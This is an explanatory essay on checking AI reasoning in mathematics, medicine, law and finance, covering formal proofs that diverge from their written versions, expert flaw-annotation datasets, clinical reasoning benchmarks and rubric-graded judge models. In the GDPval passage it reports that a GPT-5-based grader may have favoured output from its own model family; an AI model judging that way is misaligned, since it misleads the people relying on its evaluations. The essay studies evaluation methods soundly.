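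| Written argument | What the Lean code does |
|---|---|
| Factorises a polynomial wrongly | Factorises it correctly |
| Rewrites a matrix in simpler coordinates | Works with the original matrix |
| Bounds a function using four extra derivatives (Navier–Stokes) | Uses five extra derivatives |

In the first case, the theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof factorises this as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model used the correct one in its code, which compiled. The theorem is true, but a user who took the compiled code as confirmation of the written proof would have been misled.

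In the second case, both arguments are valid but different. The Navier–Stokes mismatch is subtler. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of one function using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean results need *m* + 5. The Lean results assume more and are therefore weaker, so the code does not establish the paper's estimate. The numbers differ because the two proofs sum different infinite series. Elsewhere, the bound in the code depends on a quantity that does not appear in the paper's version.

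Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. In the terms used for chains of thought, this kind of Lean check is outcome evaluation, because it confirms the conclusion but not the written steps.

They also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in all cases. People can still check the translation of a particular paper.

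### How common mismatches are

The examples in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often a formalisation compiles but fails to match its source. *Paper2Lean* (2026) gives better figures, from a system that turns whole research papers into Lean. All of the system's output compiled. Experts compared 494 formalised items with the source papers and judged 473 to be faithful. The other 21, about 4%, had compiled but did not match the papers.

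Xena reports a larger gap in the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, so Lean had not checked that result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalisations were unfinished.

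A group at ETH Zurich led by the computer scientist Martin Vechev made the broadest search for inconsistencies. Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that the group found them in publications from OpenAI and Axiom Math and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several of OpenAI's papers, the method described in the text differed from the one in the code. Cole does not classify the inconsistencies by severity, so a trivial difference in method may count the same as a missing theorem.

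Vechev's group then built HumanLean, a system meant to produce formal proofs that people can read and compare with the original paper. It formalised nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is promising, but if one paper in ten had a mismatch, a sample of nine would still contain none about 39% of the time.

People disagree about how much this matters. Leonardo de Moura, who co-founded the organisation that develops Lean, told Cole that mistakes in stating a problem are serious, but that he worries less about differences in the argument if the theorem still holds. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but less reassuring for someone who wants to learn the method or use an intermediate result from the paper elsewhere. A mathematician who borrowed the four-derivative estimate would be relying on a claim that the code does not prove. The mistakes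 Nie and colleagues found in OpenAI's preprints show that the risk is real.

Some formal proofs come with hardly any written argument to compare them with. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied a proof and convinced himself.

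Lean's kernel also can't determine whether a theorem is important, because it checks proofs of important and unimportant theorems in the same way. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes this version as less interesting than the one without a force, and probably much easier to prove.

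### Why most medical and legal reasoning does not fit

Mathematicians can usually agree on their definitions and assumptions before they start, so they only have to check the argument. In practical reasoning, people often disagree about the assumptions. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI system that plans public services for several districts, with a formal proof that no permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that their waits would be far too long. The proof is valid but does not answer their objection, which is to the requirements. Experts could add a maximum waiting time and look for a new plan, but somebody would first have to decide how long a wait is acceptable.

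The child's syrup raises the same difficulty. Lean could confirm that 20 × 15 ÷ 24 = 12.5. A proof that this child should get 12.5 ml would need further premises, such as that the parent weighed the child correctly and that the child has taken no other medicine with the same ingredient. Lean can check what follows from these premises, but not whether they are true.

Medical rules also have exceptions that nobody can list in full. A conclusion in a formal proof still follows if someone adds more premises, but a clinician's conclusion can change with one new fact, such as a history of kidney disease. A formal rule could include "unless there is a reason not to", but a person would still have to make the difficult judgment of whether there was one.

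Lawyers could formalise a filing deadline quite easily, since it only requires counting days. They would have more trouble with a term such as "reasonable notice". If a programmer defined it as 30 days, Lean could verify that a landlord who gave 31 days' notice had complied. But if the tenant argues that 31 days was unreasonable in the circumstances, the programmer has already settled that question by choosing the definition.

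## Clinicians, lawyers and scientists marking flawed reasoning: FindTheFlaws

Experts have to judge whether reasoning is sound on questions that no program can settle, such as how much notice a tenant ought to get or what a clinician should ask before giving a child medicine. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides five datasets of long solutions to difficult questions, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Gabriel Recchia and Chatrik Singh Mangat, who also ran the experiment in which freelancers researched GPT-4's answers, created the datasets with other researchers.

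| Dataset | Subject | Experts' part | Origin of the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | Two clinicians judged each question | A model's own mistakes |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | Scientists wrote the flawed solutions | Planted by experts |
| Modified TheoremQA | Questions that apply theorems | Experts reviewed the solutions and sometimes rewrote them | Planted by a model |
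| Python650 | Programming | Programmers judged arguments for and against a program | A model's arguments, some of them for the wrong verdict |
| CELS | Contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban | Specialists marked every sentence | A model's arguments, half of them for the wrong answer |

The medical errors are the most natural, because the model made them when it was supposed to answer correctly. A planted error may be more obvious than a natural one, or harder to find if a scientist designed it carefully.

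Critic models have to say whether a solution is correct or flawed and, if it is flawed, describe the error. A Claude model then decides whether the critic's description matches the expert's. In CELS, the critics do this for each sentence.

### Two clinicians and an answer key

The medical dataset began with 319 questions from MedQA, a public collection of medical exam questions. The researchers chose them adversarially, looking for questions that a language model was likely to get wrong. Two clinicians worked on each question, taking a median of 29 minutes, but they agreed with the official answer key only about 51% to 59% of the time. The researchers set aside 97 of the questions as unreliable.

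Such low agreement has at least three possible explanations. The clinicians may have been wrong, the answer key may have been wrong, or the right answer may depend on where a doctor practises. If one country's guideline starts screening at age 21 and another's at 25, a clinician trained under the second could reasonably reject an exam answer based on the first.

The way the researchers chose the questions makes faulty answer keys more likely than in an ordinary exam. Suppose that 30 questions in a collection of 1,000 have a wrong key, and that a model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly, getting 97 wrong. If it gives the medically right answer to all 30 faulty questions, those answers will be counted as wrong too. A set made up of the model's 127 apparent mistakes would then have a wrong key for 24% of its questions, compared with 3% in the original collection.

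But faulty keys cannot explain everything, because clinicians also struggled with the 222 questions that remained. An individual clinician took the same test as the critic models on these, and judged 57.7% of the solutions correctly. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Clinician accepted | Clinician rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 62 sound solutions | 57 | 5 |
| 160 flawed solutions | 89 | 71 |

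The clinician's usual mistake was to accept an argument for a wrong answer. The clinician rejected only five solutions that argued for the official answer, and there should have been many more if differences in national practice had caused most of the disagreement. The pattern looks much more like ordinary error, perhaps encouraged by persuasive text. National practice could still explain some of the 97 questions that the researchers removed.

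The labels could also be wrong, since they rest on the judgment of clinicians like the one who took the test. *FindTheFlaws* notes that a panel of several clinicians might have scored higher than one.

Clinicians objected, for example, that one solution had ignored a raised prothrombin time, a test result showing that the patient's blood is slow to clot. A checker that looked only for false statements could miss this omission.

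### Marking every sentence

Each CELS argument is 10 to 13 sentences long. Specialists marked each sentence as correct or flawed, and sentences they disagreed on count as disputed.

| | Sentences | Flawed | Disputed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 2,383 | 598 (25%) | 479 (20%) | 1,306 (55%) |
| Contract law | 268 | 104 (39%) | 45 (17%) | 119 (44%) |

The researchers had half of the arguments written to defend a wrong answer, so these rates don't measure how often a model errs when answering normally. They do show that a bad argument can contain many sound sentences. Half of the surgical sentences, about 1,190, came from arguments for a wrong answer. Even if all 598 flawed sentences were among them, nearly half of the sentences in those arguments had no agreed flaw, so a surgeon who spot-checked two or three could easily find nothing wrong.

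The disputed sentences make it hard to give a single error rate. In surgery, the share of flawed sentences is 25% if none of the disputed ones are flawed and 45% if all of them are. In contract law, the range is 39% to 56%.

Two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a statement is flawed. For example, an argument might state that a contract for the sale of land must be in writing. One lawyer might mark this correct because it is the general rule. Another might mark it flawed because courts recognise exceptions and the buyer has already moved in and paid. Both know the same law, but they disagree about how complete the statement has to be. Mathematicians had a similar difficulty with routine omissions in proofs.

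The researchers left disputed sentences out of the scores for critic models. This is sensible because those sentences have no agreed answer to compare with, but it makes the test easier than real work, where a reviewer has to judge them too.

### Right verdicts with bad explanations

In the programming dataset, models wrote arguments about whether a program worked as intended. Programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict, or about half. For example, a model can correctly identify a program as faulty but attribute the fault to a line that works.

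In a later version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report that the best model recognised these faults, by giving the same objection as the expert, 40.1% of the time. Programmers who took the same test did so 26.4% of the time. In the failures the researchers read, both people and models often missed a subtle error in an argument that reached the right conclusion.

The programmers may have scored low because they missed the error, or because they found a different one that was just as real. The test cannot separate these cases because it compares the critic's answer with only one expert's description.

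The same thing happens in science questions. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps of a trace depend on each other, wrong steps seldom affect a model's final answer. In GPQA, the multiple-choice collection behind the science dataset, a model can write the wrong notation for a molecule and still choose the right option.

### Critic models against experts

In the first tests, from early 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were usually the best critics. The later version added o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The table compares the best model on each test with the experts. The F1 scores measure how well they identify sound solutions rather than flawed ones.

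| Material | F1, best model | F1, experts | Flaw named, best model | Flaw named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 93.7 | 54.8 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Explanations of programs | 97.0 | 89.0 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Law | 90.1 | 90.7 | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Surgery | 93.6 | 94.0 | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Lojban | 90.3 | 92.1 | 86.6% | 86.7% |

The experts scored slightly higher in surgery and Lojban, but the differences were well within the margin of error. In Lojban, none of the first group of models had come close to the expert at naming errors, but within months o3 did about as well as the expert. These models are now well over a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

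The surgical comparison also favors the experts. Their score comes from the majority vote of three clinicians on only 168 sentences, 77% of which were sound. A checker that accepted every sentence would get an F1 of 87 on that sample, but only 81 on the larger set that the models marked.

The models' large lead over experts on medical exam questions calls for similar caution. MedQA has been public since 2021, so a model may have memorized the official answer and reject any solution that argues for another one. CELS was new, and on it models and experts scored about the same at spotting flaws. Memorization is not the only possible explanation, though, because the exam covers all of medicine and one clinician cannot specialize in everything.

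In law, the critics were far better than the expert at naming flaws. Claude models did especially well, while o3-mini and GPT-4o did very poorly. A Claude model also graded the descriptions, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour certain styles of explanation. A second lawyer could have settled whether the descriptions that didn't match were wrong or just different.

No independent experts took the science and theorem tests, so Recchia and colleagues instead showed o3 the correct and flawed solutions, labeled as such, and asked it to find the first error. On the science questions, o3 chose the same error as the expert 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best critic that worked without labels. So even a reader who knows which solution is wrong and can compare it with the correct one may disagree with the expert about where the first error is.

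### Right diagnoses that physicians marked down

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) made many clinicians aware that a right diagnosis can rest on bad reasoning. Jin, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model had to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and reason to an answer. Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, marked the three parts separately with the official explanation in front of them.

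GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, slightly more than the 77.8% for physicians working from memory. But 35.5% of its right answers came with a flaw in at least one part of the reasoning. That leaves about 109 of the 207 questions, or 53%, with both a right answer and flawless reasoning.

Of the model's correct answers, 27.2% had flawed image descriptions, 12.4% had flawed reasoning and 8.9% had flawed medical knowledge. In one case the model counted three CT images when there were two. In another it correctly diagnosed syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease.

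A more clinical objection was that the model picked the right answer to a question about an eye condition without giving a sound reason to exclude Argyll Robertson pupil, which looks similar but has a very different cause. This omission wouldn't affect a quiz score, but in a real patient the excluded condition might be the one that needed treatment.

To test the marking, other physicians repeated it for 34 internal medicine questions. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 for image descriptions, 0.56 for medical knowledge and 0.70 for reasoning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also found more flaws in the model's rationales, with a rank correlation of 0.92 across the specialties. This correlation is based on only nine specialties, whose questions differed in difficulty, but it suggests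 that the number of flaws found in a set of traces depends partly on who reads them.

The physicians did much better when they could look things up, answering 95.2% of the questions correctly. This is another reason not to take the clinician's poor result in *FindTheFlaws* as the limit of what doctors can do. A specialist with reference books and questions from their own field is a better checker than a doctor tested across all of medicine.

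### True statements and missing steps

GPT-4V's worst problem was reading images, and text-only cases remove it. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, built a benchmark called MedR-Bench from 1,453 published case reports. They used an automated evaluator, not clinicians, to score the reasoning of five models for three qualities:

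- **Efficiency** is the share of steps that add something new.
- **Factuality** is the share of those steps that agree with medical sources found online.
- **Completeness** is the share of the steps in the published case discussion that also appear in the model's reasoning.

Factuality was mostly above 90%, but the models often left out important steps. They were even worse at choosing which examinations a patient needed. Requests from the best model, DeepSeek-R1, covered 43.6% of the examinations the doctors in the case reports had carried out. Allowing it several rounds of requests did not help, partly because the models kept requesting results that were unavailable or already provided.

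DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed correctly 71.8% of the time when it had to choose the examinations in one round and 89.8% of the time when it received all the results. Doctors also order tests that turn out not to matter, so some of the examinations it skipped may have been unnecessary. But the 18-point gap means that at least some of them affected the diagnosis.

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, found the same weakness in newer models. Their test, OncoRounds, has 20 difficult cases of blood cancer, each with three rounds, from the first appointment to the long-term treatment plan. A model starts with a short description and has to request each further item, such as a blood count or a genetic test, before answering. The best of 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%.

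The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available. Some requested one or two items and then gave a diagnosis. Models that requested more scored higher overall (correlation 0.69).

The written reasoning nevertheless scored well, averaging 8.2 on a ten-point scale across 1,008 pieces of reasoning from 17 models. The scores came from a judge model that Braitsch and colleagues had checked against one experienced haematologist. Of the pieces scored, 91% reached the level that earlier work had proposed for high-quality clinical reasoning, and the judge found a definite error, such as stopping the search too early or clinging to a first impression, in only 8.8%. Across all 32 models, however, 41.6% of final-round diagnoses were fully correct.

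That contrast is not quite as bad as it sounds, since another 46.8% of the diagnoses were partly correct, usually because the model named the right disease but not its exact subtype. The abstract describes reasoning scores as having "decorrelated from accuracy", yet models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56. The scale measured something useful, but a trace can explain the available evidence very well before the result of the decisive test is known.

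*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in about 7% of cases a model gave the correct diagnosis without the evidence that a strict standard would require.

### A urologist reads the trace

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent study of the objections themselves. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 40 real cases from children's urology and asked for the best next step and the reasoning behind it. A urologist with more than 25 years of experience and a junior physician then marked 305 segments as they would a colleague's explanation.

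The physicians judged 160 segments correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain. "Uncertain" covered statements that were vague, overconfident or only partly true. The physicians had to write a short reason for each segment they marked incorrect or uncertain.

In one case, a boy had recovered from testicular pain. An ultrasound showed a mild varicocele (enlarged veins around the testicle), and he also had a narrowed urinary opening. The trace stated these facts correctly and sensibly ruled out an emergency. It then advised reassurance, with no further imaging or surgical referral.

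The physicians marked the advice on imaging "Incorrect: annual ultrasound is needed to track testis volume." They also thought the next step should include watching the boy's urine stream, having the family keep a diary of when he urinated, and considering an operation to widen the opening. Earlier in the trace, the model had attributed the pain to a "benign vascular or mechanical cause". The physicians marked this uncertain because its meaning was unclear.

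Kohli and colleagues asked several models to judge the same segments. The table also gives the models' results on 100 solutions from Hard2Verify, the collection of mathematical proofs.

| Judge | Sound medical segments accepted | Problem medical segments flagged | Wrong mathematical steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81.9% | 43.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 40.7% | 45.6% |
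| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93.1% | 28.3% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97.5% | 15.2% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 4.1% | 30.6% |

Every judge missed more than half of the medical problems, perhaps partly because the judges and physicians had different instructions. The physicians knew that an incomplete statement should not pass, but the judges' instructions did not mention incomplete statements. Kohli and colleagues counted uncertain segments as problems, so a judge that flagged all 74 incorrect segments and none of the 71 uncertain ones would have scored 51%. Every judge scored lower and so must have missed some incorrect segments, but only separate figures for the two groups would show how many. The judges were also mostly small or cheap models, not the strongest available.

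Kohli and colleagues propose an alternative in which a model only classifies whether one or two earlier passages establish a later one, make it plausible, fail to support it or contradict it. A program, rather than the model, then judges each segment. It tries to trace the segment back to the description of the patient through a chain of supported statements, and flags any it cannot trace.

The best version flagged 64.1% of the problem segments but accepted only 52.5% of the sound ones. Its balanced F1 of 57.7 was the highest in the study, but random guessing would score 50, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.8 by simply giving verdicts. The method mainly made the model, gpt-oss-120b, stricter. With the method, it accepted sound segments about 17 percentage points more often than problem ones, compared with about 16 points when used as an ordinary judge.

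The program found no support for 38% to 46% of the medical segments, compared with 26% to 32% of the mathematical steps. Clinicians rely on much knowledge that they do not write down, so a sound clinical remark often has no source in the text. In the boy's case, the program rightly flagged the advice against imaging, but it also flagged a statement the physicians had accepted, that an emergency was unlikely.

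These studies stay small because specialists' time is expensive. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two physicians compared 12 pairs of traces. Forty cases from one specialty are more informative, but the error rates could be quite different for a stronger model or another branch of medicine.

### Which objections a program could raise

The clinical faults differ in what a checker would need to know to find them.

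| Fault | Example | What an automated check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed contraindication | A plan for surgery ignores a raised prothrombin time | The test result and a rule that links it to the treatment |
| Outdated guideline | A diagnosis of leukaemia leaves out the current classification | The current guideline |
| Wrong urgency | A trace advises no more imaging for a boy who needs a yearly ultrasound | A follow-up rule and a judgment of the risk |
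| Question never asked | A model names a cancer without requesting the genetic tests | A list of what to ask, suited to this patient |

A contraindication is a reason not to give a treatment, and overlooking one is the easiest of these faults to check for automatically. Pharmacists already use lists of drugs that should not be taken together. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark, based on real health records, that has models check decisions against guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions. A program could do much of this reliably if the record is complete, but it would miss a conflict with a blood thinner that nobody had recorded.

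A checker can also catch the use of an outdated guideline by comparing the trace with the latest version. In OncoRounds, many models correctly recognised one patient's acute myeloid leukaemia but did not give its full subtype and risk group under the classifications published in 2022. A search for the required terms would catch this omission. The checker's own copy of the guideline must be current and from the right country, or its verdicts will be open to the same dispute as the medical exam key.

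Urgency is harder to judge. A program can look for warning signs, such as sudden severe pain, and require that any patient with one be seen the same day. But *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that triage depends on confidence that the dangerous alternatives "have been sufficiently excluded", rather than on confidence in the most likely diagnosis. What counts as sufficient depends on how bad the alternative would be and how long the patient can safely wait. Small changes matter too. *ClinicalMC* (2026) sorted 200 clinical errors by hand into five categories, one of which was the failure to notice subtle but critical changes, such as a slight shift in a laboratory result.

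Failing to ask a needed question is the fault that a step-by-step checker is least able to detect. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* calls one version of it "reasoning from silence", in which a model treats something the patient did not mention as if it were absent. For example, a model might assume that a child took no cold remedy because the parent didn't mention one.

A checklist would catch the most common omissions. A program could require every trace that recommends a dose of syrup to first mention the child's other medicines and allergies. It could also compare the tests a model requested with those usual for the suspected disease. If the suspected disease is wrong, though, the program will check for the wrong tests.

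Another of the five categories in *ClinicalMC* was the opposite fault, unnecessary tests and treatments. Longer checklists can miss this fault, because a model could pass one by ordering everything on it, even though a clinician would object to the needless scans.

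## Turning expert judgment into rubrics that a model applies: health, law and finance

Having specialists read every answer a model gives is too expensive, but a lawyer can write down once what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A judge model can then mark any number of answers against that list. The rubric Pathak and colleagues used for coherence and factuality applies the same four dimensions to every text, whereas professionals in health, law and finance now write a separate rubric for each task.

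The method in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, is typical:

1. A professional writes a question drawn from their own work, and 10 to 30 criteria for the answer. Each criterion covers one point and needs only a yes or a no.
2. They give each criterion a weight from −10 to +10. Positive weights reward what a good answer contains, and negative ones penalise errors, irrelevant material and harmful advice.
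3. A judge model reads an answer and decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. An answer "meets" a negative criterion by containing the fault.
4. A program calculates the score:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back. Under the (invented) local law, a landlord who has the tenant's new address must return the deposit or send a list of deductions within 30 days. This landlord sent the list after 41 days. A lawyer writes four criteria, and the judge marks one model's answer:

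| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the 30-day limit | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Concludes that the landlord's list came too late | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Asks whether the tenant gave the landlord a new address | +6 | No | 0 |
| Tells the tenant that there is no deadline for going to court | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The score is (10 + 8 − 8) ÷ 24, or 42%. Without the harmful statement about the deadline, it would be 75%. An answer with only the harmful statement would score −33%, although PRBench never reports an average below zero for a model.

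The formula matters when people compare scores. To compare categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula, which scores an answer by where its total falls between the worst and best possible totals. Here those are −8 and 24, a range of 32 points. The same answer is 18 points above the worst total, so it gets 18 ÷ 32, or 56%.

### HealthBench, PRBench and ProfBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) established this approach for medical conversations, with criteria written by physicians. PRBench then applied it to law and finance. Its lawyers all had a law degree, and its finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Nvidia, covers finance and consulting as well as physics and chemistry. Of its 38 experts, 45% had a doctorate and 18% an MBA.

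| | HealthBench | PRBench | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Physicians | 182 lawyers and finance professionals | 38 scientists, consultants and finance professionals |
| Tasks | 5,000 | 1,100 | 80 |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 19,356 | 2,448 |
| Leading scores in 2025 | 67.2% (GPT-5) | 51% in finance, 50% in law | 65.9% (GPT-5) |

On the harder half of PRBench, the best scores were 39% in finance and 37% in law. All these figures are for models from 2025, and current models would probably score higher. The figures also don't show that law is harder for models than health, because the benchmarks use different scoring rules. ProfBench, for example, has no negative weights.

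In all three benchmarks, the judge marks the answer a user would see, not the raw chain of thought. Some criteria cover the reasoning in that answer. PRBench has a category for applying the law to the facts, and another for showing the formulas and steps a finance professional would need to check the work. Akyürek and colleagues report that models often reached correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning.

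Wang and colleagues classify 62.9% of their criteria as reasoning, 34.1% as extracting information and 3% as style. But one of their example reasoning criteria, for a memo on financing vaccines, requires the answer to state that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments. A judge can mark this as met if the statement appears, even if nothing in the memo supports it. Similarly, in the tenant's case, an answer that miscounted the 41 days as 35 would still meet the second criterion. Such rubrics are better for checking that a step is present than for checking that it follows from the steps before it.

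Some newer rubrics grade the argument more directly. *BenGER* (2026) uses cases in German law, where lawyers learn to write an opinion in fixed steps: state the question, define the legal term, apply it to the facts and draw the conclusion. The criteria for these steps carry 90 of the 100 points. *LexRubric* (2026), which covers Chinese law, has 4,151 criteria for reasoning and logic, about a third of its total. In finance, the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that BigFinanceBench uses 15,656 criteria to grade 928 analyst tasks.

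HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, has less detailed rubrics. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts about two criteria per question, compared with about 11 in HealthBench.

### Why experts' agreement with each other is the yardstick

A judge model that agrees with experts 66% of the time may still be performing well, because no judge can agree with both of two experts who disagree. Its agreement rate should be compared with how often two experts agree with each other.

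A judge can agree with an expert more often than a second expert does. Suppose that on every criterion, three-quarters of experts would say yes and the rest no. Two experts chosen at random agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen expert 75% of the time.

If a model judge agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, it can replace a second expert without lowering the average agreement. Its verdicts may still be wrong, because the experts may share a mistake. It may also disagree with an expert about different things than a second expert would, such as a dangerous omission rather than style.

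Two studies compared whole pieces of work instead of scoring them against weighted criteria. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts choose between a model's work and a professional's. They then trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same choice. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists which of two answers to a client's question was better, and had GPT-4 make the same comparisons.

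| Study | Field | Judge and expert | Expert and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | Macro-F1 of 80.1 | Macro-F1 of 81.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Science and business | Macro-F1 of 79.2 | About 96 (estimated) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | 44 occupations | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Dietetics | 64% | 75% |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Mental health | 60% | 72% |

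The judges in the first two rows have almost the same score, but the one in PRBench looks as good as an expert and the one in Wang and colleagues' study looks far worse. This is because Wang and colleagues' experts agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.912 compared with only 0.589 in PRBench. If two markers say yes equally often, their macro-F1 is (1 + kappa) ÷ 2, so a kappa of 0.912 gives about 96%. A judge can therefore reach "expert level" because it is good or because the experts often disagree, and readers need both the judge's score and the experts' agreement to tell which.

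HealthBench's validation gave lower figures than PRBench's, both for the judge and for the physicians, according to Akyürek and colleagues.

In a medical example, the experts' agreement with each other changed over time. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how AI-written clinical notes rank under rubrics written by clinicians and by a model. In the first four experiments, rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed better (median correlations of 0.47 to 0.57) than rankings from a clinician's and the model's (0.34 to 0.44). In later experiments, agreement between clinicians and the model was 0.42 to 0.46, about the same as agreement between clinicians. But agreement between clinicians had fallen to between 0.38 and 0.43, probably because most notes had become similarly good and were harder to rank.

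The grader in GDPval came within about five points of the experts, but it did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because it favoured output from models in its own family. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, including some that required internet access, because the grader could not mark them reliably.

Szymanski and colleagues used 25 questions in each field, so each question is worth four percentage points. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised both of the judge's percentages by four points, or one question. The written explanations are better evidence. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it gave a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. Dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to advice that left out the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. GPT-4 often missed such problems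 and praised answers for their detail. It is an old model, but newer judges are uneven too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately on each one.

Agreement between judge models is no substitute for agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric's wording made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

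### A fault that no criterion mentions

Suppose the answer about the deposit also included advice to sue the letting agent, who never held the money. A lawyer would see at once that the tenant could lose the case. None of the four criteria covers whom to sue, so the score would stay at 42%.

This is the main objection to rubrics, and Farrow and colleagues tested it in medicine. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from three benchmarks, HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Without reference to the rubric, a second model inserted one clinical error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including a wrong dose, a missed contraindication and a failure to ask for information. The judge then graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

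On all three benchmarks, the damaged copy most often got the same score as the original. Counting each tie as half a win, the original beat its damaged copy 59.9% of the time on HealthBench and close to 50% of the time on HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics are much shorter.

Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, assessed the errors in 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed especially well about wrong doses and wrong thresholds, which were among the errors that the rubrics detected worst. In one of the paper's examples, a dose a hundred times too high doesn't change the score.

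A physician who writes a rubric for a question about chest pain will probably include a criterion for sending the patient to hospital, and the rubrics did detect many errors of that kind. But any number in an answer can be wrong, and nobody can write a criterion for each one. The study shows that a high score is weak evidence that an answer contains no dangerous error. It does not show how often models make these errors on their own, because the errors were planted.

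### Adding general criteria

One way to cover unforeseen faults is to add criteria that apply to any answer, such as "contains no factual errors", but the judge then has to find those faults without help, like any critic model. Farrow and colleagues found that general criteria barely separated the originals from the damaged copies. The chance that the original scored higher, again counting ties as half, was 54% with general criteria and 61% with criteria specific to the question.

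A separate experiment used pairs of correct and false answers from the MedHallu collection. With a general rubric, the results depended heavily on how capable the judge was. Detailed rubrics narrowed the gap between judges, mostly by giving them particular facts to check. Removing the criteria about facts lowered the same measure on the hardest pairs from 79% to 66% and raised the share of tied scores from 4% to 39%.

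More specific criteria, each describing one of the 13 types of error, worked better for some types. With them, the judge detected 91% of invented studies, 86% of cases where the answer made a minor problem sound urgent, and 62% of wrong treatments. But it also flagged real studies as invented, particularly ones published after its training data ended. The test was also lenient, because the criteria named exactly the types of error the researchers had planted.

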